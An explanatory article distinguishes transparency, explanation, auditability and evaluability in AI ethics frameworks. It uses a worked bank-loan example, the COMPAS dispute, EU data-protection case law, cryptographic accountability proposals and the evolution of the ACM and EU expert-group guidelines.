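# Transparency, auditability and evaluability as requirements separate from explanation in AI ethics frameworks

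## What transparency, explanation, audit and evaluation each ask for

Transparency, auditability and evaluability are requirements that AI ethics frameworks place, under varying names, on AI systems and the organisations that build or use them. These frameworks are documents in which a government, an international body or a company sets out principles for AI systems, often with advice on how to meet them. Transparency means that information about a system, its data, its makers and its use is available to those entitled to it. Auditability means that someone independent can examine the system and the organisation behind it against stated criteria. Evaluability is the extent to which a test can reliably and credibly settle whether the system has the properties its makers claim.

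Explainability is something else again: the capacity to give people an understandable account of how or why a system produced an output. It attracts much of the attention because a trained model may combine millions of numerical features, and nobody can read a reason off them directly. But an account of one result leaves open whether the account is true and whether the system works. In *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Verma, Padh and Thelisson observe that people often run these terms together. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that the field has no broadly agreed definitions and sorts the terms by the question each one answers. How a model functions, or how it produced a given output, is a matter of interpretability. How people designed, tested and govern the system is a matter of transparency, and what evidence an investigator would need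 is a matter of traceability. (The US standards institute NIST also sorts its terms by question, using "what", "how" and "why".)

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on personal loans. The model takes 31 facts about an applicant and estimates the probability that the applicant will default within two years. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone whose estimate is above 0.12, and to have a loan officer review each refusal with an estimate below 0.20 before the letter goes out. In September 2026 a woman applies for a loan, the model returns 0.17, and the bank turns her down.

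A bank's website lists the kinds of data its model uses (credit-bureau records, account history, income), the firm that built the model and the office that handles complaints. This is the most familiar form of transparency. The description is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

She needs the letter for that. It gives two reasons: she is using a large share of her credit limit, and she missed a payment in the last six months. In the United States, Regulation B governs such letters. According to a summary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must be specific, indicate the principal reasons for the refusal, and accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the rule to algorithms too complex for the lender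 to identify its reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, but its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026, still includes the sections on notifications and record retention.

Accurate reasons may still leave the applicant unable to judge the decision. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) gave each of 8,860 UK adults five invented credit decisions and one of four kinds of explanation. Some decisions rested on wrong data or a flawed rule, and participants had to accept or challenge each one. Those who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident about challenging it, but on average they judged the decisions less well. The applicants were hypothetical and the algorithm was simplified, so the result may not apply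 to people contesting their own refusals. It is still evidence against assuming that a fuller explanation protects the applicant better.

Unlike the website and the letter, a log entry records what happened. The entry for this refusal might look like this.

```
decision       A-20931
time           2026-09-14 10:42:07 UTC
model          retail-credit, version 4.2
inputs         31 values, stored copy 7c1e-b4
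estimate       0.17 (probability of default)
rule           refuse above 0.12 (lending policy LP-9, version 3)
outcome        refused
reasons sent   R04 high share of credit limit in use
               R11 missed payment in last 6 months
reviewed by    loan officer 118, 11:05:31 UTC
written by     decision server
```

If the woman replies that the missed payment was never hers, the bank can open the stored copy and see what the model received. Traceability means keeping records that allow this kind of reconstruction. Mittelstadt points out that explanation also depends on it, because without the right data nobody can compute an explanation after the model has produced its output. What to record is a practical choice. For *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) worked with a federal agency whose system extracts information from environmental permits. They collected version numbers,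 timestamps, completion states, the model's confidence in each item and users' corrections. They advise against collecting everything, partly for privacy and partly because a mass of records can itself be opaque.

If the bank's log lacks the "reviewed by" field, it cannot show whether the bank followed its own review policy, no matter how many refusals it contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for AI agents, which are systems that act by calling software tools. If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant recorded steps contains, compliance is undecidable from the record. "Undecidable" is a third verdict alongside "comply" and "violate", and it is stronger than "not yet known" because further reading of the same log will never settle the question.

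An auditor, unlike the applicant, can inspect the records and question them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out a procedure modelled on financial audit. The auditor first identifies the system's components and the relevant processes around it. The bank then submits documents meant to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms an initial opinion on the assumption that they are genuine. The auditor then verifies that the evidence is accurate before forming a final opinion. At the bank, verification might mean drawing sixty refusals at random, rerunning their stored inputs through version 4.2 and comparing the results with the log.

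The log itself needs to be checked for alterations and missing entries. Nian and colleagues grade records from a table that anyone with access can edit unnoticed, through logs that allow only additions, to entries chained by hashes (short fingerprints of the content, so that changing one entry breaks the later links) and entries with digital signatures. Signatures can't show whether the log is complete, because nobody can sign an entry that was never written. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore requires comparing the log with a record that the system under audit does not write. The bank's mailing system could provide that record. If it sent 1,212 refusal letters in September and the log holds 1,190 refusals, 22 decisions are unaccounted for.

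The last requirement, evaluation, is a test with a pass mark. To test the bank's claim that the model's estimates are accurate, an evaluator takes 2,000 past borrowers whom the model scored between 0.08 and 0.12 and counts how many defaulted within two years. If the estimates are right, the share should lie between 8 and 12 per cent, and the bank records that range as the pass mark before the count begins. If 270 defaulted, the share is 13.5 per cent and the model fails. The evaluator can find this out without knowing why anyone was refused or how the model reaches its figures.

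### How the requirements come apart

A lender can satisfy one of these requirements and fail another. For example, its software might work out two reasons for refusing an applicant, print them in the letter and store nothing. The applicant would have an explanation, but an auditor who later wanted to know whether those were the real reasons would have no inputs, version number or copy of the letter to check. The CFPB's text of Regulation B addresses this gap by requiring lenders to keep the application, the other recorded information they used to evaluate it, and a copy of the written statement of reasons.

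Suppose the bank replaces its model with a neural network so large that no one can say how it weighs the 31 inputs, but logs every decision as before. The bank can still document and test this opaque model thoroughly. An auditor can reproduce the estimate of 0.17, check that the same cut-off applied to every applicant and confirm that an officer reviewed the borderline cases, and an evaluator can count defaults.

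Verma, Padh and Thelisson define transparency, explainability and auditability separately. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making processes and context of use. Explainability makes those decision-making processes visible and understandable to people, often in real time. An audit is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of compliance with existing standards. A system is auditable if it and the processes by which its makers develop, test, deploy and maintain it can undergo such an evaluation "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". On this view, an audit can provide oversight where explanation is lacking. Auditability depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs and to the model's attributes. It also includes the related idea of reviewability, which likewise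 centres on documents and logs.

They add immediately that transparency and explainability are "critical contributory factors" in an effective audit, and later in the chapter they list the opacity of black-box models among the technical barriers to auditing. The two positions are compatible because the need for explanation depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor can check whether the bank applied its cut-off evenly from the log alone. It is harder to check whether the model treats postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. Comparing refusal rates may reveal a disparity, but tracing it to the postcode and repairing it requires some understanding of the model. A published description helps more modestly, since an auditor who knows the system's purpose and data sources knows what to request. An audit is therefore possible "regardless", but the word is too strong when applied to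 how much the audit will find.

One of the chapter's cases shows that understanding a model may not reveal that it discriminates. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a simple rule-based profile to help select students for checks on their grants, based on their type of education, age, and distance from their parents' home. The profile was easy to explain, but it discriminated indirectly, above all against students with a non-European migration background. External audits revealed this, using data and documentation that DUO supplied. An explanation of any single selection would not have shown it, because the discrimination was visible only in the pattern across many students. The minister apologised in 2024, and the government announced 61 million euros in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

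Testing and auditing also require different things. A researcher with black-box access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs, could send the bank's model ten thousand made-up applications and measure how it treats them. This would test the model, but the researcher could not tell whether it was the same version that refused the woman in September. Conversely, the bank might keep perfect records but claim only that it "lends responsibly". An auditor could then read every entry but would have no specific standard to check the records against.

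According to Zhao, a claim is auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that will settle it (which must be obtainable and have named writers), and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it doesn't specify these. The bank's claim would be auditable if it read: "Under policy LP-9, version 3, a loan officer reviewed every September refusal with an estimate below 0.20 before the letter went out." One refusal that demonstrably lacked a review contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every such refusal and a review for each. In any other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

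### What evaluability means

The word "evaluability" is rare in official AI texts, but it has a settled meaning in programme evaluation, which assesses whether public programmes and aid projects work. The OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines it as the "extent to which an intervention can be evaluated in a reliable and credible fashion". An older version, with "activity or project" in place of "intervention", was already widely used. BetterEvaluation's *Evaluability assessment* draws on a review of 133 documents published since 1979 and reports apparently widespread agreement on the term among international development agencies.

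According to the glossary's note, some evaluability assessments review a proposed project early to find out whether its objectives are adequately defined and its results verifiable. If a literacy programme sets out to "strengthen reading culture" and never measures how well the children read at the start, it can't be evaluated later. *Planning Evaluability Assessments* (2013), written for Britain's Department for International Development, recommends examining whether evaluation is possible in principle, given the nature of the project.

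The OECD considers the glossary applicable in any field of public policy. When the term is applied to AI, the thing being evaluated is a claimed property of a system rather than an intervention. In this sense, the credit model is evaluable only for accepted borrowers. Its estimates for them can be checked with the test of 2,000 loans, because those borrowers went on to repay or default. The refused applicants have no outcomes to count because the bank never lent to them, so no amount of logging will show whether the woman with the estimate of 0.17 would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally turn away.

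The glossary describes audit as an independent, objective form of quality assurance directed at risk management, control and governance, and evaluation as a way to determine the worth or significance of an intervention. The two overlap more in AI, where an audit often includes tests of the model and "evaluation" commonly has the narrower meaning of measuring performance.

Official frameworks use other names for the same concern. One is "assessment". The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote in 2019 that auditability enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes. Another is "verifiability". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a research report that influenced the vocabulary, says that outsiders cannot easily verify developers' claims about their systems, and proposes giving third-party auditors privileged and secure access to private information so that they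 can check those claims. Technical guidance tends to use "testing". Rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, refer to access for evaluation. Access is only part of the idea, since an evaluator with full access to a model still needs a claim that some result could refute.

### Four questions

Researchers disagree about what auditability is a property of. Verma and colleagues treat it as a property of the system and the processes around it. Waltersdorfer and colleagues define it as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts (documents, logs and other evidence) for answering concrete audit questions. Under the second definition, the bank's model may be auditable for the bank's audit department but not for a journalist.

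A requirement therefore means little unless it is clear who receives the information, what the information is about, which criterion applies, and what power the recipient has to act. The bank's five items differ in all four respects.

| | Who receives it | About what | Against which criterion | With what power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published description | Anyone | The system in general | Often none; at best a list of items to disclose | Complain, or borrow elsewhere |
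| Reasons for refusal | The applicant | One decision | The factors the model actually scored | Correct the data, reapply, dispute the refusal |
| Log entry | Bank staff and those they admit | One decision | The list of required fields | None by itself |
| Audit | The auditor, then readers of the audit report | Decisions, controls and the organisation | Criteria fixed before the work starts | Give an adverse opinion, which a regulator may follow up |
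| Test | The evaluator, who may be the bank | One measured property | The pass mark | Whatever the bank or the law attaches to failure |

The first and last columns come closest to what philosophers call accountability. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) divides accountability into responsibility for a decision, answerability for it and, with less agreement among theorists, liability to sanctions. Answerability requires one party to be able and willing to reveal its reasons, and another to be entitled to request them. The paper argues that a public body can answer directly, by being transparent to citizens, or indirectly, by being transparent to auditors. After analysing 16 guideline documents on AI in the public sector, it concludes that the debate needs more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and what auditing is for.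 In the paper's example, a department passes over a public employee for promotion with the help of ranking software. She may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel office, but not from the manager who pressed the office to use the software.

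## 2016 to 2018: Doubts about explanation and the first calls for audit

### Testing a secret score

COMPAS is a set of risk scores, sold by the US company Northpointe, that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a test of the scores, which it had carried out without knowing exactly how the software calculated them. ProPublica reported that Northpointe had described the basics of the formula, which includes factors such as education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

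ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters worked from public records instead. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the sheriff of Broward County released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records. A check of 400 random cases found an error rate of 3.75 per cent. ProPublica took its definition of reoffending from Northpointe, whose guide for practitioners says the score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". COMPAS was evaluable because the reporters could check that claim against court records.

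The scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as "higher risk". It then compared its classification with what 7,214 defendants did over the next two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
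| Scored low, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. When the reporters counted only high scores, the ratio rose to about three to one (16 per cent against 5 per cent).

Northpointe denied that the results were correct or accurately reflected the model's performance. In a longer reply that July, its researchers relied on the comparison in the last row. If 63 per cent of higher-risk black defendants and 59 per cent of higher-risk white defendants reoffend, the label means roughly the same for both groups. They attributed the unequal errors to the groups' different rates of reoffending. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, who worked outside the company, also said that the study's statistics were faulty and that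 it had failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased.

Both sides' figures can be right at once, because simple arithmetic connects them:

```
false positive rate  =  p / (1 - p)  x  (1 - v) / v  x  s

p   share of the group that reoffends
v   share of its higher-risk members who reoffend
s   share of its reoffenders who have a higher-risk score
```

Suppose that v, the share of flagged defendants who reoffend, were 0.60 and s, the share of reoffenders who are flagged, were 0.65 for both black and white defendants. With the sample's reoffending rates (0.514 for black defendants and 0.394 for white defendants), the score would still wrongly flag 46 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 28 per cent of the white ones. While the reoffending rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise v, s and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged. ProPublica could measure the error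 rates without any explanation of the model, but its test couldn't settle which of the three measures should be equal, and nobody had set a pass mark beforehand.

For accuracy, there was something close to a standard. Northpointe's validation study cited a rule of thumb that a satisfactory score should rank a pair of defendants correctly at least 70 per cent of the time. ProPublica measured 63.6 per cent using the three risk categories and 66.4 per cent using the ten-point scale. Northpointe had reported 68 per cent.

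Like most outside tests, the study could not trace the disparity to any of the 137 questions behind the scores, or show how far new arrests reflected new crimes rather than where the police were looking.

### Does European law give a right to an explanation?

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and applied it from May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person affected may ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, in the preamble.

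In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation contained no right to have a particular decision explained. Recitals are not legally binding, and the legislators had left explanation out of Article 22's list of safeguards. The phrase about "logic" in Article 15 also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which govern the notice an organisation gives when it collects data. The organisation has not made a decision at that point, so the phrase there can only refer to how the system works in general. Wachter and her co-authors thought it must mean the same in Article 15, and called the result a right to be informed.

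Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other rights, especially the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be separated from explaining an individual decision, since someone who understood how a model treats its inputs, and knew her own inputs, could work out why she got her result.

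The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a telephone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court had already found the agency's disclosure inadequate, and the Vienna court in charge of enforcement asked the Court of Justice exactly what information the agency had to give her.

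The Court held that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It also drew on recital 71. The ruling settles the point against Wachter and her co-authors, but only for decisions within Article 22. The Court had ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the agency's client draws strongly on it. A bank whose loan officer genuinely reviews each borderline refusal might still fall outside Article 22.

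The Court held that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used, even if the procedure is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, a kind of explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed with Chris Russell in 2017.

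The Vienna court also worried that if CK could not check what the agency told her, a company could supply false information. The court's expert had proposed giving her the data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this information, the agency would add a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It pointed to CK's separate right to see her own data and make sure they are correct, and it required the agency to explain why the "actual" profile differed from the result it had sent her, though she would still depend on the agency for the truth of that explanation.

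Dun & Bradstreet had also pleaded trade secrecy, and Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Vienna court had asked whether that body should also verify the information's accuracy. The Court's answer mentions only the weighing. Data protection authorities do have the power under the GDPR to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, so one of them could compare an explanation with the system behind it, but the ruling does not oblige it to. (The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a right to explanation of its own.)

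### Proving that a decision followed the rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, proposed a technical answer to CK's difficulty in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), eight years before the ruling. They disagreed with what they called the dominant position in the legal literature, that transparency would make automated decisions accountable. The most obvious form of transparency is publishing a system's source code, which they argued is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability.

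Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because code is hard to read, even for experts. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used internet security software, came from a common programming error and went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could inspect. The code of a machine learning system reveals even less, because it contains the learning method but not the rule the system learned from its data. A program's behaviour may also depend on the time of day or the other software around it. Even someone who has read the published rule may not know whether the organisation used it in her case.

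Publishing decision rules and the data behind them can also do harm. Tax cheats would study the signs that trigger an inspection, and lenders would have to reveal their customers' finances along with their formulas.

Kroll and colleagues also criticised auditing, by which they mainly meant black-box testing. Such testing covers a tiny part of the possible inputs and doesn't reveal why two similar cases came out differently. White-box access, where the tester can see the system's internal structure, allows better-chosen tests. But even with this access, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can determine for all programs whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. They therefore recommended designing systems so that the properties people care about are provable from the start.

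They cared most about "procedural regularity", meaning that the decision-maker applied the same announced rule in every case and did not devise it to disadvantage anyone in particular. A bank that refuses loans by computer would use their scheme as follows.

1. Before it decides any applications, the bank computes a *cryptographic commitment* to its decision rule. This is a short string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from the string, and the bank cannot later produce a different rule that fits it. The bank publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, and keeps the key that opens it.
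2. For each application it makes two more commitments, one to the applicant's data and one to the outcome.
3. It then issues a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome. The proof reveals none of the three.
4. If the applicant disputes the refusal, a court can order the bank to open the envelopes. A bank that refuses, or whose key does not fit, has visibly misbehaved, and the court can assume the worst about the contents.

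To illustrate the third step, Kroll and colleagues describe two millionaires at lunch who want the richer one to pay. A zero-knowledge proof lets them find out which of them is richer without either disclosing her wealth. Similarly, the bank's applicants could learn that the bank had judged them all by the same rule, because every proof would refer to the same published string.

Programs that make random choices are harder to audit. The US State Department holds an annual lottery for 50,000 residence visas, and some applicants suspect that it favours people whom the government likes. In the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year, programming errors did produce wrong results at first. Publishing the software would not let applicants check the results, because it takes random numbers from the operating system and would pick different winners if someone ran it again. Publishing the list of entrants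 would violate their privacy. Kroll and colleagues proposed that the Department commit to its software and to the applications, then derive all the random numbers from one starting value, the seed. It could make the seed by combining numbers drawn at a public ceremony with a secret number to which it had committed earlier. An overseer could then replay the lottery exactly, and the Department could not keep rerunning it to get winners it liked.

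The method has limits, and its inventors acknowledge several of them. Proving that a rule was applied consistently does not show that the rule is good. Proofs also cover only the cases entered into the system. In the lottery, it is technically difficult to show that nobody added invented entrants. The bank could leave out refusals, so an auditor would still need an outside record for comparison. A proof about software cannot establish that a loan officer read the file. With machine learning, no designer wrote the rule, so someone must first specify the property it should have, such as giving the same score if an applicant's gender is reversed.

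Commitments could have shown that Broward County scored every defendant with the same COMPAS formula, but they would not have revealed the unequal error rates, which depended on what the defendants did afterwards. Kim (2017) argued more generally, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code, so even the best technical tools cannot rule it out and organisations should keep auditing outcomes for discrimination. Kroll and colleagues had suggested that US law might prevent an organisation from correcting a disparity found in an audit, but Kim defended auditing despite its limits. Since commitments check whether the same rule was applied to everyone and audits check the outcomes for discrimination, a lender could reasonably owe its applicants both.

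### Do the limits of transparency apply to audit?

In *Seeing without knowing*, the communication scholar Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, questioned the more basic assumption that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They listed ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Some of their objections should also apply to audit, because it too begins with looking at a system.

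| Limit of transparency | Does it apply to audit? |
|---|---|
| Exposure changes nothing if the powerful can ignore it | Yes. An adverse opinion also needs someone able to act on it |
| Disclosure can harm people, especially vulnerable groups | Less. The auditor can read private records in confidence |
| An organisation can hide what matters in a mass of documents | Partly. An auditor can demand particular records, but must know that they exist |
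| It suggests a choice between total secrecy and total openness | Hardly. Confidential access lies between the two |
| It leaves individuals to find, interpret and judge the information | Hardly. A specialist does that work for them |
| It does not necessarily build trust | Yes. The public has to trust the auditor too |
| Professionals protect their exclusive expertise | Yes. Auditors are themselves a profession with expertise to protect |
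| Seeing a system is not the same as understanding it | Partly. An auditor can experiment with the system as well as look |
| Even its builders may be unable to explain it | Partly. An auditor can measure results, but may not find the cause |
| Systems change, so disclosure captures one moment | Yes. An audit covers one version and one period |

Audit works best when the problem with transparency is who would receive the information. Most members of the public don't have the time or training to study a scoring model, and publishing the personal data behind it would be wrong. A trained auditor bound to confidentiality can examine both the model and the data, but everyone else then has to rely on the auditor's report about things they can't see.

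The limit that audit shares most fully is a lack of power to force change. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 paper, concluded that "without a critical audience, algorithms cannot be held accountable". ProPublica could serve as a model of such an audience, but it had no authority to make Northpointe or Broward County change anything. An official auditor may have more authority, depending on the legal consequences of its findings.

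Ananny and Crawford explicitly warn that an audit that ignores time will miss how earlier versions of a system worked and why they changed. Version numbers and stored inputs partly meet this objection for past decisions. They do not help with a system that updates itself after every decision, because, as Kroll and colleagues noted, a disclosed rule is obsolete before anyone can analyse it.

Ananny and Crawford's remedy was to look across a system rather than inside it, examining people and institutions as well as code. By that standard, ProPublica's study was incomplete because it measured the scores but not what judges did with them. An audit can include the judges, but only if whoever commissions it sets a broad enough scope.

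### The computing profession's two lists

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computing professionals, had by then included auditability in its own list of principles. Its US and European policy committees jointly issued *Principles for Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* in 2017. The seven principles are awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. None is called "transparency", despite the document's title.

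The separate headings cover different practices. Under explanation, the ACM encouraged institutions to explain both an algorithm's procedures and its specific decisions. Auditability meant recording models, algorithms, data and decisions so that someone could examine them if harm was suspected. Validation and testing required institutions to check their own models, including for discriminatory harm. The accountability principle linked the three by making institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the results arose. Institutions with opaque models were therefore still expected to keep records and run tests.

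ACM (2022) was still recommending the seven principles in comments on the US government's AI research plan. That October, the society published a revision. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) expanded the list to nine. It kept explanation under the heading "interpretability and explainability", where interpretability covers the procedures that algorithms follow and explainability covers their specific decisions. The text now warns against after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect how the system reached its conclusion, and adds that in some contexts a wrong explanation may be worse than none.

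Auditability now shares a principle with contestability, which covers the earlier demand for redress. This pairing ties audit more closely to the person who complains. The records must let auditors both inspect and replicate results, and organisations should publish their auditing strategies so that outsiders can suggest improvements. The principle still emphasises cases where someone suspects or alleges harm, although the individuals affected may not be able to detect harm like that in the COMPAS case.

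Validation and testing no longer had its own heading. Test cases and their results moved to maintainability, and routine assessments for discriminatory harm moved to minimising harm. Outside testing moved to a new principle called transparency. Baeza-Yates and Matthews call there for compulsory independent verification of systems with a critical impact on life and well-being, and say that developers should facilitate third-party testing in the public interest. A footnote gives examples of how developers can do this, such as providing access and programming interfaces and deleting terms of service that discourage testers from publishing their findings.

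This demands more than the 2017 list did, since it brings in testers the developer does not employ. The arrangement is less clear, however. A company could publish thorough documentation, refuse all access for testing, and still claim with some justification to have done much of what the transparency principle asks. It would likely defend the refusal by citing privacy, trade secrets or the risk of gaming. The statement says these can justify restricting access to qualified individuals, but not limiting third-party scrutiny.

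## 2018 to 2021: How international guidelines placed audit under accountability

The ACM's 2017 list gave auditability its own heading. The international bodies that drew up AI principles over the next four years used fewer, broader headings and had to decide where audit belonged. The European Union's experts placed it under transparency in December 2018, then moved it to accountability in April 2019. When audit is part of transparency, a company that explains its system well can argue that it has already done its duty, but placing audit under accountability means the system must still be open to audit.

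### The draft of December 2018

The European Commission set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines. Many principles for AI ethics already existed. Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the aim was to give developers practical guidance, so that signing up to voluntary guidelines would not become "an empty PR-exercise".

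The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) starts from five principles, derives ten requirements from them, and ends with a list of questions for developers. Four of the principles come from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be fair. The fifth, explicability, had recently been coined by the AI4People project, whose lead author, Luciano Floridi, was a member of the group. It combines intelligibility with explainability, and its inventors meant it to cover the need for both transparency and accountability.

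The draft divides explicability into business model transparency, which means telling people what a system's developers and users intend, and technological transparency. Technological transparency implies that systems are "auditable, comprehensible and intelligible by human beings" with different levels of expertise. A footnote to "auditable" mentions "an IT audit of the algorithm" and "a procedural audit of the data supply chain". The group did not elaborate, but the bank's credit model illustrates a possible reason for wanting both. An IT audit would examine version 4.2 of the model and the software around it. A procedural audit would trace the 31 facts about each applicant back to the credit bureau and the account records. If the woman's missed payment was someone else's, the procedural audit is more likely to find the mistake, because the error was already in the data the model received.

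The draft puts audit under explicability, so its accountability requirement covers little besides remedies. These include compensation, fault-finding and reconciliation. According to the draft, a victim of discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much as money.

The group did not keep to this arrangement. In its questions for developers, it asks under accountability whether they plan an external audit, and under transparency whether they keep records that make the system auditable. It also defined explainability broadly, as the capability to "describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by which a system decides and learns, along with the origin of its data. Inspecting and reproducing a system's mechanisms is an auditor's work. A bank that could rerun every stored application would meet much of this definition without giving any applicant a reason.

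The draft's chapter on technical methods is clearer, with separate entries for "Traceability & Auditability" and "Explanation". The group wrote that traceability cannot always tell us why a system reached a decision, but "it can tell us how it came about". The bank's log, for instance, shows how an estimate of 0.17 led to a refusal, but not why the inputs produced 0.17. Traceability facilitates auditability, which the draft defines as enabling the monitoring and verification of algorithms, data and design processes. The group added that regulators would have to undergo a "digital transformation" and develop tools before they could do this work.

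The draft covers evaluability under another heading, robustness, without using the term. It requires that independent evaluation can confirm and reproduce the accuracy of a system's results, but acknowledges that complexity, opacity and sensitivity to training conditions often make this difficult.

### AlgorithmWatch's objections

The consultation on the draft lasted six weeks. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, published a response whose principal author was the philosopher Michele Loi. According to the response, 24 of the group's 52 members represented business and 5 represented civil society.

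Loi (2019), in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, objected that the draft required records without considering the drawbacks. Documenting every decision and all the data fed to a system may conflict with the privacy of the people concerned. Companies and governments often treat their models as secrets. People who understand a system's logic may also manipulate it, which is unfair to those who don't. Loi wanted the group to advise regulators on these conflicts, but did not conclude that systems should stay opaque.

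He also warned that, because neural networks and other black-box methods were spreading, applying traceability and auditability to every system could make most current AI development "a dead end", so companies and public bodies were unlikely to accept these values. This overstates the difficulty of auditability, because an organisation can log, rerun and test a neural network that nobody understands. The objection is stronger against the draft's wording, which required systems to be auditable, comprehensible and intelligible all at once. The draft's entry on explanation called it "necessary to be able to understand why" a trustworthy system behaved as it did, but described this as an open problem for neural networks. Strictly, then, no neural network could have qualified as trustworthy.

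Other objections concern what audit needs to work. Loi argued that accountability is pointless if a society lacks people with the information, skills, motivation and time to assess AI systems. Most people will simply hope that they can trust a system, and their trust is well placed only if "a more competent, motivated, inquisitive, and sceptical minority" can check it. He thought that the people a system affects, and not only experts, need to be alert to inaccuracy and unfairness, because some of it appears only once the system is in use. He also asked whether a system remains the same one after retraining, which an auditor has to decide before relying on an earlier report.

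Loi also pointed out that statistical predictions cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, as the dispute over COMPAS had shown, and asked for guidance on choosing among them. The draft's questions cover only which definition applies and how developers measure it. An auditor can use the developer's answer, but then the organisation under audit has chosen the criterion it is judged by.

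### The text of April 2019

The group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It had received more than 500 comments by then, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Member states had also given their views, and Smuha reports that the group released a summary of how it had dealt with the feedback. A change in the text that matches one of Loi's objections therefore can't be assumed to result from his response.

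| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and requirements | Five and ten | Four and seven ("do good" is no longer a principle) |
| Contents of transparency | Explainability; openness about data sources, development and stakeholders | Traceability, explainability, communication |
| Place of auditability | Explicability, and a list of technical methods | Accountability |
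| Other contents of accountability | Compensation, fault-finding, reconciliation | Reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress |
| Trade secrets | No provision | Auditability need not make intellectual property public |
| Systems nobody can explain | An open research problem | Other measures "may be required" |

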